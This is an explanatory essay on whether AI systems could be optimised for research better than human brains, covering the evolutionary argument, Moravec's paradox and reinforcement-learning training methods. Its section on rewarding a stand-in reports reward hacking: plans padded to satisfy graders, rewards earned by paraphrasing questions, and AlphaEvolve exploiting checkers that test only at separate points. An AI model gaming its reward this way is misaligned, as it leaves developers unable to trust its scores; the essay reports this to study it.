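# Why AI systems could be optimised for research in ways human brains were not, and what that implies for research speed

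## The argument and the terms it uses

People do research with brains that evolved long before science existed. Companies, by contrast, build artificial intelligence (AI) systems for chosen purposes, and research can be one of them. Several writers have concluded that AI systems could become better researchers than people, and that science and technology would then advance much faster than they do now. The idea goes back to the 1960s. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give a compact recent version in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper about the problems that a burst of technological change would pose for governments and other institutions.

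### The passage and its premises

The argument takes up one paragraph of the paper. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that people manage to do science "only by repurposing a general reasoning ability", whereas AI researchers could be "intensely optimised for producing research contributions". A list of further advantages follows. Broken into steps, the paragraph runs:

1. Evolution did not select human brains for science. It favoured general reasoning because that helped people survive in the ancestral environment.
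2. Developers can optimise AI systems for research directly.
3. AI systems can train for longer than a human lifetime. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a system that spends the equivalent of a million years learning an area of mathematics only five years old.
4. One AI system can be expert in many fields, and so can bring insights from one field to bear on another.
5. AI systems can think faster than people, can run in many copies, and can stay on one problem for the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes.
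6. No principle keeps AI systems from matching, or passing, the best human insight, intuition and creativity.

The conclusion is that research could go much faster than it does today.

These premises are not independent. MacAskill and Moorhouse derive the million years of training (premise 3) from AI systems running fast and in parallel (premise 5), so any doubt about speed and copies is also a doubt about training. Nearly all the premises are about what *could* happen. Premise 6 is the weakest in form because it is only a claim that no barrier exists, which doesn't give a reason to expect that anyone will get there. To conclude what is likely, MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on the rest of the paper, where they estimate how fast AI is growing.

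### Computing, copies and speed

Those estimates use the term *FLOP*, which means one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as adding two numbers. Training OpenAI's GPT-4, a language model (a program that reads and writes text), took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to a chart in MacAskill and Moorhouse. If all eight billion people on Earth each did one addition every second, they would need about 83 million years to do that many.

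A *token* is the unit of text that a language model reads or writes, on average about three quarters of an English word. Companies charge by the token, so the price per token is a useful measure of how cheap running AI models has become. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and by March 2025 a better model cost about four cents per million.

*Training* is the process that sets a model's internal numbers by repeated adjustment on data or on scored attempts. It resembles a course of driving lessons. *Inference* means running the trained model to produce output, and it resembles the drive to work every morning afterwards. The comparison fails in one respect, and the argument depends on the failure. Every human driver has to take the lessons, but developers can train a model once and then run as many copies as their computers have room for. A *copy* is one running instance of a trained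 model, just as the same calculator app open on two phones makes two copies of one program. (A copy that can take actions, such as running code, is an *agent*.)

*Serial speed* is how fast one copy of an AI system completes steps that must be done in order. Knitting a scarf is serial because each row is knitted onto the last, so only a faster knitter will finish it sooner. *Parallel work* is work that many copies do at the same time, like ten people shelling one sack of peas. Extra copies save time only where the steps do not depend on each other.

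A million years of study in a field that is five years old means 200,000 years of study per calendar year. One copy of an AI system working at 200,000 times human pace would reach that rate, and 200,000 copies working at human pace would too. But those 200,000 copies would amount to one very experienced mathematician only if they could pool what they had learned.

### What the passage adds to the paper

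The paper discusses the special advantages late in its argument for faster technological progress, and its main case does not depend on them. The main case uses the estimated growth of AI *research effort*, which MacAskill and Moorhouse define informally as the number of remote human researchers who would make the same contribution as all the AI systems at work. When they wrote, the computing available for inference was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together these trends allow about 25 times as many AI workers each year, while human research effort grows by about 4%.

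MacAskill and Moorhouse then suppose that the trend lasts until *parity*, when the research effort of all AI systems equals that of all human researchers. They estimate that there are roughly ten million human researchers. One year after parity, at the same rate of growth, AI systems would contribute as much research effort as 250 million people. They put growth of this kind into an economic model of how ideas accumulate, allowing for diminishing returns, and get a century of technological progress within a decade.

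MacAskill and Moorhouse then raise objections to their own model. Research needs physical experiments as well as thought. Some experiments have to happen one after another, and some, such as drug trials in people, are hard to speed up. Laboratories and pilot plants cost money, and additional thought becomes less and less useful without equipment. They reply that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if high-energy physics made no progress. They add that thought would be so abundant that it would be worth devoting millions of years of it to designing the best possible experiments. They introduce the special advantages only after this, with the word "Finally".

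To be cautious about experiments and equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply the growth in research effort they require by ten. The passage is a consideration on the other side, but they do not quantify it or lower the requirement to account for AI systems being better suited to research.

The count already includes part of what the passage describes, though. More computing for inference can go into more copies or into longer serial reasoning by each copy, and MacAskill and Moorhouse include it either way, so citing speed and copies as a further advantage risks counting them twice. The new element in the passage is quality, meaning minds fitted to the work, with more practice and wider knowledge than any person has. MacAskill and Moorhouse deliberately leave this out of the count, giving no estimate of growth from abilities beyond the human level. They do give a reason to think it matters.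 Human researchers differ only modestly in brain size and years of schooling, yet in some fields the exceptional ones are hundreds of times more productive than their peers.

It is less clear that the quality of researchers answers the preceding objection, because a drug trial takes just as long however good the researcher is. Better researchers could help only indirectly, by needing fewer trials or choosing better ones.

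### Good, Vinge and Bostrom

Most of the premises already appeared in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a 1965 essay by the British mathematician I. J. Good. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good expected computers' pulses to become a million times faster than the brain's, but because the brain does so much in parallel, he concluded that the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" too. He estimated that a person can learn at most ten million statements in a lifetime, which a machine of the early 1960s could already store. Good also had a version of premise 6. People still had the advantage in imagination, but much of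 what takes imagination in an amateur chess player is routine for a master, and he thought the same was true of other kinds of thinking.

MacAskill and Moorhouse adopted the phrase "intelligence explosion", but their conclusion doesn't depend on AI systems entering a loop of improving themselves. They wrote in their announcement of the paper that they expect very rapid progress even without one, provided that AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers.

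The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, argued that progress would become "much more rapid" once something more intelligent than people was driving it. He compared this to the step from natural selection, which tries things out in the world, to people, who can run a "what if" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations even faster would speed up progress again. But Vinge also recognised that speed alone might achieve little. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running fast, from a "strong" kind that is more than a faster clock, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. This matters for the six premises because speed, copies and long focus multiply the ability a system already has, and would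 not produce new ideas in a system that can't have them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into a three-way distinction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, illustrates the distinction with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

| Form of superintelligence | What it is | Premises it matches |
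|---|---|---|
| Speed | A system that does what a human mind does, but much faster | 5 (fast thinking, long focus) |
| Collective | Many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing one | 5 (many copies) |
| Quality | A system that can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot | 2, 4 and 6 |

Premise 3 belongs in two places because training for more than a lifetime uses speed and copies to produce quality. Premise 1 is about people and is meant to suggest that abilities beyond theirs are possible. A group of people can also have expertise in many fields between them, but the claim in premise 4 is that a single AI mind would hold all of it.

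*Superintelligence 5* illustrates the difference between speed and numbers with the example of looking up a fact on the internet. Someone who thinks and types ten times faster will find it in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching side by side will find it only a little sooner than one. Groups also spend effort on communication. Speed has its own limits outside pure thought. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes Bostrom's illustration that a mind running ten thousand times faster than a brain could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, though it must be a thesis that needs no laboratory work.

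Bostrom also listed ten advantages of digital minds, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints, and one of them is very close to premises 1 and 2. People find seeing easy and geometry hard, although seeing takes a massive amount of computation, because they have dedicated neural machinery for vision and none for geometry. A mind with similar machinery for engineering or programming would have a big advantage over people, who must rely on "clunky general-purpose cognition". Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* covers much the same ground and distinguishes serial from parallel speed.

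### Three claims that need separate support

Discussions of this subject often fail to distinguish three claims that each need their own support: that AI can do research, that AI can do it better than people, and that research as a whole will speed up.

Parity belongs with the first of these. It requires enough AI systems that can between them do almost all the thinking research involves, but it doesn't require genius. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a starting population of 100,000 AI researchers at the level of a human expert, a hundredth of the human total. At 25-fold growth a year, they would match the number of human researchers in about 17 months, even if none of them became cleverer.

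The scientist B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to construct human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if a machine could reach the ordinary human level, then at double the cost it could fairly probably go far beyond it. Bowden was judging the claim that AI can match people. Good was defending the claim that it can surpass them, and the six premises are mainly an argument for that second claim.

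AI can be far better than people at one part of research without speeding up the whole. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have needed 80 years to produce what AlphaFold did in one, but they note that experiments still allow finer analysis of properties essential to how a drug works. So a drug developer who gets a protein's structure immediately still has most of the waiting to do. Conversely, by the paper's count, a large enough number of merely competent AI researchers would speed up research without surpassing anyone.

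The argument that better researchers would mean faster research also assumes that a shortage of thinking mainly holds research back. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as the later book, says explicitly that human brain power is "arguably" the chief limit on the rate at which civilisation develops. But in the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, the commenter PhilGoetz reported that significant advances per scientist had fallen by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and concluded that adding scientists now achieves roughly nothing because the scientific community cannot absorb what they produce. Another commenter, who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, explained the fall differently, saying that the easy experiments are done first and each later one is harder. The same commenter pointed out that if the number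 of scientists made no difference, science could shrink to its size in the 1700s and progress would continue at today's rate.

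## Were human brains shaped for research?

A system is *optimised for* a task if some process selected or adjusted it because of how well it did that task. Greyhounds are optimised for running because breeders kept the puppies of the fastest dogs. A greyhound may also be good at catching frisbees, but it is not optimised for that, because nobody bred greyhounds to do it.

Natural selection has shaped human brains by changing genes over many generations, while learning changes the connections between brain cells within one life. The premise that evolution did not select human brains for science is only about genes, but some of the best objections to it are about learning.

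### What natural selection favoured

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Ege Erdil (2024) gives two conditions for natural selection to have refined a skill heavily. The skill must be old, because selection is slow, and doing it better must have greatly increased how many descendants an individual left. Research meets neither condition, unlike seeing and walking, which meet both.

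The Cambridge scientist Ross King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, writes that the scientific method arose only once, in seventeenth-century Europe. That was about 15 human generations ago, which is little time for brains to adapt to it. Erdil points out that even antibiotic resistance can take hundreds of generations to predominate among bacteria in a laboratory. Mathematical proof is older than science, but Euclid lived only some 90 generations ago. Today's ten million or so researchers are only about one person in 800, and the share was far smaller in earlier centuries. Even if a talent for research had led people to have larger families, too few people did research for this to change the species much.

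MacAskill and Moorhouse say that natural selection favoured a general reasoning ability. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the word "general". It argues that people are specialists in physical survival, and that they seem general only because they measure generality by the range of things people can do. If so, the premise that human brains were not shaped for research would be stronger, since scientists would be relying on brains specialised for something else. But it would also be harder to explain how those brains developed quantum mechanics.

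The human genome is also too small to contain the wiring of an adult brain. It has about three billion base pairs, or less than a gigabyte of information. Erdil estimates that describing the brain's 100 trillion or so connections at one byte each would take 100 terabytes, more than 100,000 times as much. Genes can set the brain's general layout, the way connections change with experience, and some instincts. A mathematician's brain acquired the rest through learning, so the premise applies to the layout and the learning procedure, and much less to the trained mathematician.

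### The limits of the organ

The brain runs on about 20 watts. Erdil puts its raw processing power close to that of an H100, an AI chip that draws up to 700 watts. Low power consumption matters to an animal that has to find its own food, but much less to a research institute that can buy electricity. Despite its low power consumption, the brain uses 66 percent of a four-year-old's calories, according to Popular Science's *We should build a baby-brained artificial intelligence*.

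Human brains are also limited in size. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, so a newborn's brain is less than a third of its adult volume and does most of its growing later, in years when the child can do little for itself. According to Bostrom, the adult brain is about three and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's and a fifth the size of a sperm whale's. The comparison with the whale is a reason not to read too much into size. Bostrom puts human working memory, the information a person can keep in mind at once, at four or five items. People therefore have to write down a proof with twenty interlocking conditions, and he suggests that a mind with a larger working memory might immediately see relationships that people have to work out step by step.

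Human researchers are also limited by their lifespan, which *Less is More* (2025), a paper on the limitations of natural intelligence, lists with energy as the two limits that have always applied. A scientist may study until the age of 30 and then has one career, usually in one field. When that career ends, nobody can copy everything the scientist knows. Colleagues keep only what the scientist wrote down or taught to students, and every child is born without any of that knowledge.

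In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse mention a less obvious limit of brains, their inability to do *weight sharing*. An image-recognition program can use the same small set of numbers to detect edges in every part of a picture, so an improvement learned from one part applies everywhere. A brain has separate cells for separate parts of the visual field, and each group has to learn separately. It is unclear how much this hinders a physicist.

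Most of these limits would remain even if human brains had evolved for research. After a million years of natural selection for skill at physics, people would still have to eat, give birth and die. The limits are therefore a separate reason to think that machines could do better, and arguably a firmer one, because it does not depend on what our ancestors' brains evolved to do.

### Bostrom's two remarks

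MacAskill and Moorhouse support the evolutionary premise with a footnote quoting two remarks from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In one, he writes that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". The argument is that intelligence rose slowly, and once the first species reached the necessary level, technology developed far too quickly for natural selection to make that species much smarter. We should therefore expect humans to be near the minimum intelligence required. Bostrom's claim that human brains are low on the scale of what is possible goes beyond the premise, which is only that they evolved for some other purpose.

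The "stupidest possible" argument assumes that intelligence was the last ingredient of civilisation to arrive, which is doubtful. *Homo sapiens* is around 300,000 years old, but farming is only about 12,000 years old. People apparently had brains much like ours long before something else, perhaps a stable climate or denser populations, made farming possible, and their intelligence may have been well above the minimum needed. This weakens the argument, but it gives no reason to think that human intelligence is anywhere near the maximum.

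Bostrom also speculates that progress on philosophy's "eternal problems" has been slow because the human cortex is unsuited to them, and that the most celebrated philosophers are "like dogs walking on their hind legs". The new idea here is that a brain can suit some subjects much better than others, and that even the best person who ever lived might be bad at the least suitable ones. But slow progress has other possible causes. Philosophers can rarely test an answer decisively, and when a subject does acquire decisive tests, as physics did, people stop calling it philosophy. It is not obvious that a better cortex would provide such tests.

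### The case that brains suit science well

Babies may already do something like science. According to Scientific American's *Little Scientists*, psychologists since the late 1970s have studied what young children do instead of relying on what they say, and have found them far more rational than earlier researchers believed. Popular Science reports that infants can form hypotheses about how the world works at 11 months. If so, a central part of research is an old ability that natural selection would have tended to improve, and people in the seventeenth century added instruments, institutions and habits.

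In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people owe their dominance less to individual cleverness than to being very good at learning from one another, which lets know-how accumulate. Science relies on this ability. A physics student learns in a few years what others needed centuries to find. Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, describes culture as a supply of better training data for each new generation, and argues that learning is much faster than genetic change. On his deliberately low figure of two adjustments per second, a brain makes about 1.5 billion adjustments by the age of 25, while the genes go through roughly one round of selection. But evolved cultural learning fits science imperfectly, because researchers have to notice which steps in a method are pointless. Cultural learning leans towards adopting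 what already works, and small children will copy even the pointless steps of a demonstration.

Brain areas that evolved for one task can also work very well for another, as the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene has argued from the case of reading. Writing is about 5,000 years old, too new for a reading organ to have evolved, yet readers of very different scripts use nearly the same patch of the brain's visual system, in a region that otherwise recognises objects and faces. Mathematics draws on older circuits for quantity and space. A brain area's original function can still interfere with its new one. It helps an animal to recognise an object from either side, and Dehaene thinks this is why children learning to read confuse b with d, though they overcome this by adulthood. A brain area that evolved for something else may therefore be a poor fit for a new task, but practice can make the misfit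 small.

Schools and universities are a stronger objection to the premise than any of this, because they fit the definition of optimising. They select people from a pool of billions for their performance and adjust them through some twenty years of practice. If aptitude for research followed a bell curve, the top one in 800 people would be at least three standard deviations above the average, and the best of eight billion would be more than six above it. Real selection is much less thorough, since many talented children never get the schooling, but a working mathematician has still been optimised for mathematics.

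Schools cannot change the basic design of the brains they teach. In a discussion of embryo selection, Bostrom points out that choosing the best one in ten for ten generations in a row raises a trait much more than choosing the best one in 100 once. Universities choose afresh from each generation, and the next generation starts from much the same genes, so they find people at the top of the human range without raising that top.

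### Moravec's paradox

If evolution mostly improved old skills, those should be the hardest for machines to match. The roboticist Hans Moravec described such a pattern, now called *Moravec's paradox*, in *Mind Children* (1988). Computers could fairly easily reach an adult's level at checkers or intelligence tests, but engineers could not give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Similarly, Erdil notes that machines could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but did not match people at outlining each cat in a photograph until the 2010s. Moravec's explanation was that the brain's sensory and motor areas embody a billion years of experience, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He concluded that abstract thought is not especially hard in itself and only seems so because people are new to it.

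Erdil also suggests identifying the skills that evolution neglected by looking for large differences between people who have practised equally. One mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another, whereas nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as a neighbour's. In December 2024 he forecast that AI would take over the abstract parts of mathematics and scientific research relatively early, and the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons later. Robots still found physical work hard in November 2026, consistent with his forecast. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) reports that they fail at simple tasks that a seven-year-old has mastered, such as opening drawers, even after training on over a million recorded movements.

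In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has tested the paradox. AI researchers pay attention to tasks on which people and machines differ, because those are interesting. They ignore the many tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, and the many that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Leaving those tasks out makes people and machines look like opposites. *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* concludes more mildly that what is hard for people and what is hard for machines are just poorly aligned. Vision also fits the paradox poorly. It was a standard example of a skill that evolved long ago and is therefore hard for machines, until machine performance rose sharply in about 2012. Narayanan notes that the main scientific ideas had existed since the 1980s and that the breakthrough needed faster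 chips.

He also doubts that abstract reasoning is a separate skill. Moravec himself thought that reasoning works only because much older knowledge of the physical world supports it. If so, engineers might have to reproduce that older, highly refined part first, and it wouldn't help them that reasoning evolved recently. Language models have made progress in mathematics without having bodies, which counts against a strong version of this view. It doesn't refute a weaker version, since the models learned from text by people who had bodies and wrote down much of what they knew.

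### From "not optimised" to "easily surpassed"

Evolution never prepared people for research, but it may not follow that machines will easily surpass them at it. Arithmetic, chess and mathematical proof allow a rough check of that inference, since natural selection presumably neglected all three about equally.

The step works for arithmetic because people had written down exact procedures long before computers existed, and engineers only had to build machines that carried them out quickly.

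Chess took longer. Programmers started on it around 1950, and in 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, about three decades after that deadline. Computers now play far better than people, but surpassing them was not easy.

Automated proof looked promising even earlier. King recalls that the Logic Theorist, a program from the 1950s, showed computers could prove theorems. For decades afterwards, machines only occasionally settled open problems on their own, such as the Robbins conjecture in algebra in 1996. They did not begin to settle many until the 2020s. Nobody has a general method for finding a proof, and the number of possible sequences of steps grows very rapidly as proofs get longer.

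Evolution did not prepare humans for arithmetic, chess or proof, yet computers took almost no time to do arithmetic well, nearly half a century for chess and around seventy years for proof. Evolution did not prepare humans to predict stock prices either, and that has been hard for machines too. The difficulty for a machine evidently also depends on whether anyone can state a procedure for the task, whether the rules are fixed, and how easily a program can check an attempt. Programs can easily check sums, chess games and formal proofs, but a chemist's hypothesis is often harder to check.

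Research also draws on both old and new skills. In August 2026 King listed ways in which human scientists were still better than AI, including physical grounding, a feel for experiments, social intelligence and a sense of which questions are important. Several of these look like old skills that natural selection did refine, so the premise that human brains were not shaped for research applies better to theoretical work such as algebra than to hands-on experiments.

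On its own, this premise supports the claim that there is room to improve on human research ability. Animal vision has been under selection for hundreds of millions of years, which is some reason to think it is about as good as its materials allow. There is no comparable reason to think that human research ability is close to a ceiling. But someone still has to find the better design, and the history of the brain gives little indication of how hard that will be.

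## What it means to optimise an AI system for research

Developers choose the general layout of a modern AI system, and training sets the billions of numbers inside it, so what the system becomes good at depends largely on what the training rewards. Language models usually go through two kinds of training, which reward different things.

*Pretraining* comes first. The model predicts each next token in an enormous amount of text, and a training procedure adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Predicting well takes a great deal of knowledge, some of it scientific. But the model is rewarded for predicting what people wrote, whether or not it is true. If most writers on a subject repeat the same mistake, the model scores best by predicting that mistake. A pretrained model may turn out to be useful in research, but like the human brain, it was not optimised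 for it.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The premise that developers can optimise AI systems directly for research is mostly about this second kind of training.

In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that training a model to copy human worked solutions limits its performance and keeps it from finding better ways of reasoning that people don't use. They instead rewarded a pretrained model from the Chinese company DeepSeek for correct final answers and a fixed answer format, without constraining how it reasoned. Its accuracy on a hard American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. They concluded that the pretrained model already had much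 of the potential for this reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing brought it out.

### One learning step

DeepSeek's method is *group relative policy optimisation*, and many other projects use it or a close variant. One step goes like this:

1. The model makes several separate attempts at the same question. (DeepSeek used 16.)
2. A checker scores each attempt, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
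3. A program works out each attempt's *advantage*, which is its score minus the group's mean score, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the scores are).
4. The program adjusts the model's numbers to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Larger advantages lead to larger adjustments.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two succeed. The mean score is 2/8 = 0.25. The two successes are 0.75 above the mean and the six failures are 0.25 below it, so the average squared distance from the mean is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625)/8 = 0.1875. The standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.433. Each success therefore gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If only one of the eight attempts had succeeded, its advantage would have been +2.65, so the method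 reinforces each success more strongly when successes are rarer.

The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so if a correct solution contains a pointless detour, training makes the detour more likely too. Training favours useful habits only over many questions, because they appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones. This is tolerable for a page of algebra but much worse for a project with hundreds of steps, where a single 0 at the end gives little indication of which step went wrong. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, reports that rewards this sparse can make training on long tasks stall or collapse.

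### When every attempt fails

If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the mean of zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the computing it used. The advantages are also zero when all eight succeed, but then there was little left to learn.

*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability that a group of attempts contains both successes and failures, without which the model learns nothing from the group. If each of *G* attempts succeeds with probability *p*, this is 1 − *p*^*G* − (1 − *p*)^*G*. For eight attempts, it is about 90% if each has a one-in-four chance of success, but only 0.8% if each has a one-in-a-thousand chance, in which case the model learns nothing from about 124 groups out of 125.

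A developer teaching a model school mathematics can avoid the problem by picking questions of the right difficulty. At the frontier of knowledge, the questions that matter are often ones that every attempt so far has failed to answer. More of the same training may not help much. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) followed 147 problems that a small model had failed to solve in 64 attempts each. After 1,200 training steps, more than three quarters of them still yielded no successes. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) adds that groups of attempts without a signal become more common as training goes on, because the model gets every attempt at the easy questions right while still getting every attempt at the hard ones wrong.

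Several remedies rely on someone already knowing the answer. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* gave the small model parts of a larger model's solution. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) used solutions from leading models to identify which skill a weaker model lacked, then showed it an easier problem that needed that skill. The weaker model's accuracy on 98 hard problems rose from 0% to 46.9%. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) lists similar methods for long tasks in which a model takes many actions, including one that uses the right answer to correct failed attempts. These are good ways to help a weak model catch up with a strong one, but they can't be used on problems that nobody has solved.

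A model can also set itself easier problems. In *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026), the model writes "stepping stones" that isolate parts of a hard problem, and it can learn from these without an answer key. Training it on a majority vote among its own answers to the hard problem would teach it many mistakes. On 9,218 problems where a small model was uncertain, no answer won half the votes in 28% of cases, and in the rest the winning answer was right only 69% of the time.

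AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, avoids voting because it works in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof handles a problem it can't solve. It generates many variants, such as simplified or more general versions, and trains on those, with Lean checking its proofs, before it returns to the original. On two sets of past competition problems, this raised the share solved by about 15 percentage points compared with a long search without the extra training. Nobody has to know the answer in advance, so the method could in principle work on open problems.

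The other remedy is to give partial credit. If scores can take any value, eight attempts that all fall short of the record will still usually get different scores, and the best of them gets a positive advantage. This works well for making a program faster, but it is harder to apply to proving a conjecture, because there is often no good measure of how close a failed proof came.

### What can supply the score

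Research offers several kinds of feedback, and they differ enormously in cost and delay.

| Signal | Usual wait | Use in training so far |
|---|---|---|
| A program accepts a proof | Seconds or minutes | Direct, on millions of problems |
| A measured score, such as running time | Minutes | Direct, sometimes on a single open problem |
| An expert's opinion of an idea or plan | Hours to weeks | Mostly through a model acting as grader |
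| A theory's worth in hindsight | Decades | Only through stand-ins such as citations |

Lean is the most reliable of these checkers and takes the fewest resources to run. AlphaProof first learned from a large body of code and mathematical text, and then from about 300,000 steps of human-written proofs. Its developers then used a language model to translate about a million ordinary mathematics problems into about 80 million formal statements, which AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove. Mistranslations did not harm the training, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statements. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Each solution took two to three days.

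In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained a freely available model on one open problem at a time, using 50 steps of 512 attempts each, for about $500 per problem. The model wrote a program for a standard calculation that ran in 2,198 microseconds on one type of AI chip, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry in a competition. The method also slightly improved the best known bound in a Paul Erdős problem about dividing up whole numbers, from 0.380924 to 0.380876, and raised the score for cleaning up noisy data from single cells from 0.64 to 0.71.

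Yuksekgonul and colleagues also had to change what the training rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, which suits a product that has to work every time. A discovery needs only one excellent attempt, even if the other 25,599 are terrible. Their version weights each attempt by *e*^(*βR*), where *R* is the attempt's score. A larger *β* gives the best attempts more weight, which shifts the objective from the average score towards the maximum. Optimising a system for research can therefore mean either producing a good general researcher or training a model on one problem until the problem is solved and then discarding the model.

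In most of these cases the feedback takes minutes. *CURIO* (2026) trains a model on seven discovery tasks, such as packing 26 circles as tightly as possible, and allows each candidate program about 9 to 18 minutes to run. Plenty of science can't be scored like that. A medical trial takes years, and nobody would let a half-trained model learn by trial and error on patients.

Developers can train AI systems for such work using opinions of a plan before anyone carries it out. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), Goel, Hazra and colleagues at Meta had one language model read published papers and extract from each a research goal and ten requirements for a good plan. They trained a second model to write plans from the goal alone, with a frozen copy of that model grading the plans against the requirements. In a study that took 225 hours of their time, human experts preferred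 the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the goals. The experts judged only the plans, so it is unclear how much better the research would have turned out. Other researchers have trained a reward model, which predicts scores, on scientists' ratings of ideas.

A training run can't wait decades to see whether a new theory holds up, but it can use the many past cases where the outcome is already known. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and period, and trained a model to pick the paper in each pair with more citations. The model was right 82.7% of the time, up from 69.7% before training, although GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without special training. They then trained a second model to propose ideas, rewarding it for those the first model ranked highly.

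Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, did something similar with computer science papers, and their results show the difference between training by imitation and training by reward. The original model produced ideas with high estimated impact 30.66% of the time. Training it to reproduce the ideas in published papers lowered this to 26.61%, and reinforcement learning on predicted citations then raised it to 51.66%. The ideas are too new to have citations, so the improvement is only in estimated impact, and nobody yet knows whether the ideas are good.

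### Rewarding a stand-in

Correct answers, grades and citations are proxies for good research. One objection is that a system trained on a proxy learns to score well on it rather than to do good research, and that the harder developers train the system, the less its score reflects the quality of its research. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

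This happens in practice. The plans in Goel and colleagues' early experiments became much longer, because a longer plan is more likely to touch on each requirement and because language models tend to favour long answers when grading. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that in some earlier training sets a model could earn reward by paraphrasing the question, since the question and the grading criteria came from the same part of the source paper. Measured scores can have loopholes too. AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, searches for mathematical constructions by repeatedly rewriting programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that it exploited checkers that tested a condition only at separate points. For example, a function that was supposed to be positive everywhere could pass such a test and still be negative between those points.

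Developers can repair each flaw once they find it. Goel and colleagues put a strict limit on the length of the final plan. Wang and colleagues took the question from a paper's goal and background, and the criteria from its method and experiments. This reduced the leakage of criteria into questions to 3.7%, compared with 11.9% to 34.1% in earlier datasets. Such repairs are fairly convincing when someone can recognise a bad result by looking at it, as with a bloated plan, but they help less when the reward is based on citations. A model that proposes fashionable ideas would score well for years, and its developers might agree that the ideas looked promising. Kale and colleagues make roughly this criticism of Tong and colleagues' method, saying it may respond to a topic's popularity. Their own reward model judges each idea together with the goal it is meant to serve, which should help, but it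 still learns from citations.

Developers can also stop training before the damage is done. DeepSeek's experience gives an idea of how much training they give up by doing so. Guo and colleagues trained their first model for 10,400 steps on answers that a program could check. In the last stage of training a later version, they used rewards from a model of human preferences for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because they found that using these rewards for longer could lead the model to exploit its grader. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote of AI researchers "intensely optimised" for research. This evidence suggests that how intensely developers can optimise a system using a reward signal depends on how hard the signal is to exploit.

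By that standard Lean is the best signal available, but it is still a stand-in. It guarantees that a proof is correct, but not that the formal statement is the one the mathematician had in mind or that the result is worth having. AlphaProof's training also rewarded short proofs, which don't always help people understand. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the general point that checkable rewards are less noisy than human preferences but usually capture only a narrow notion of quality.

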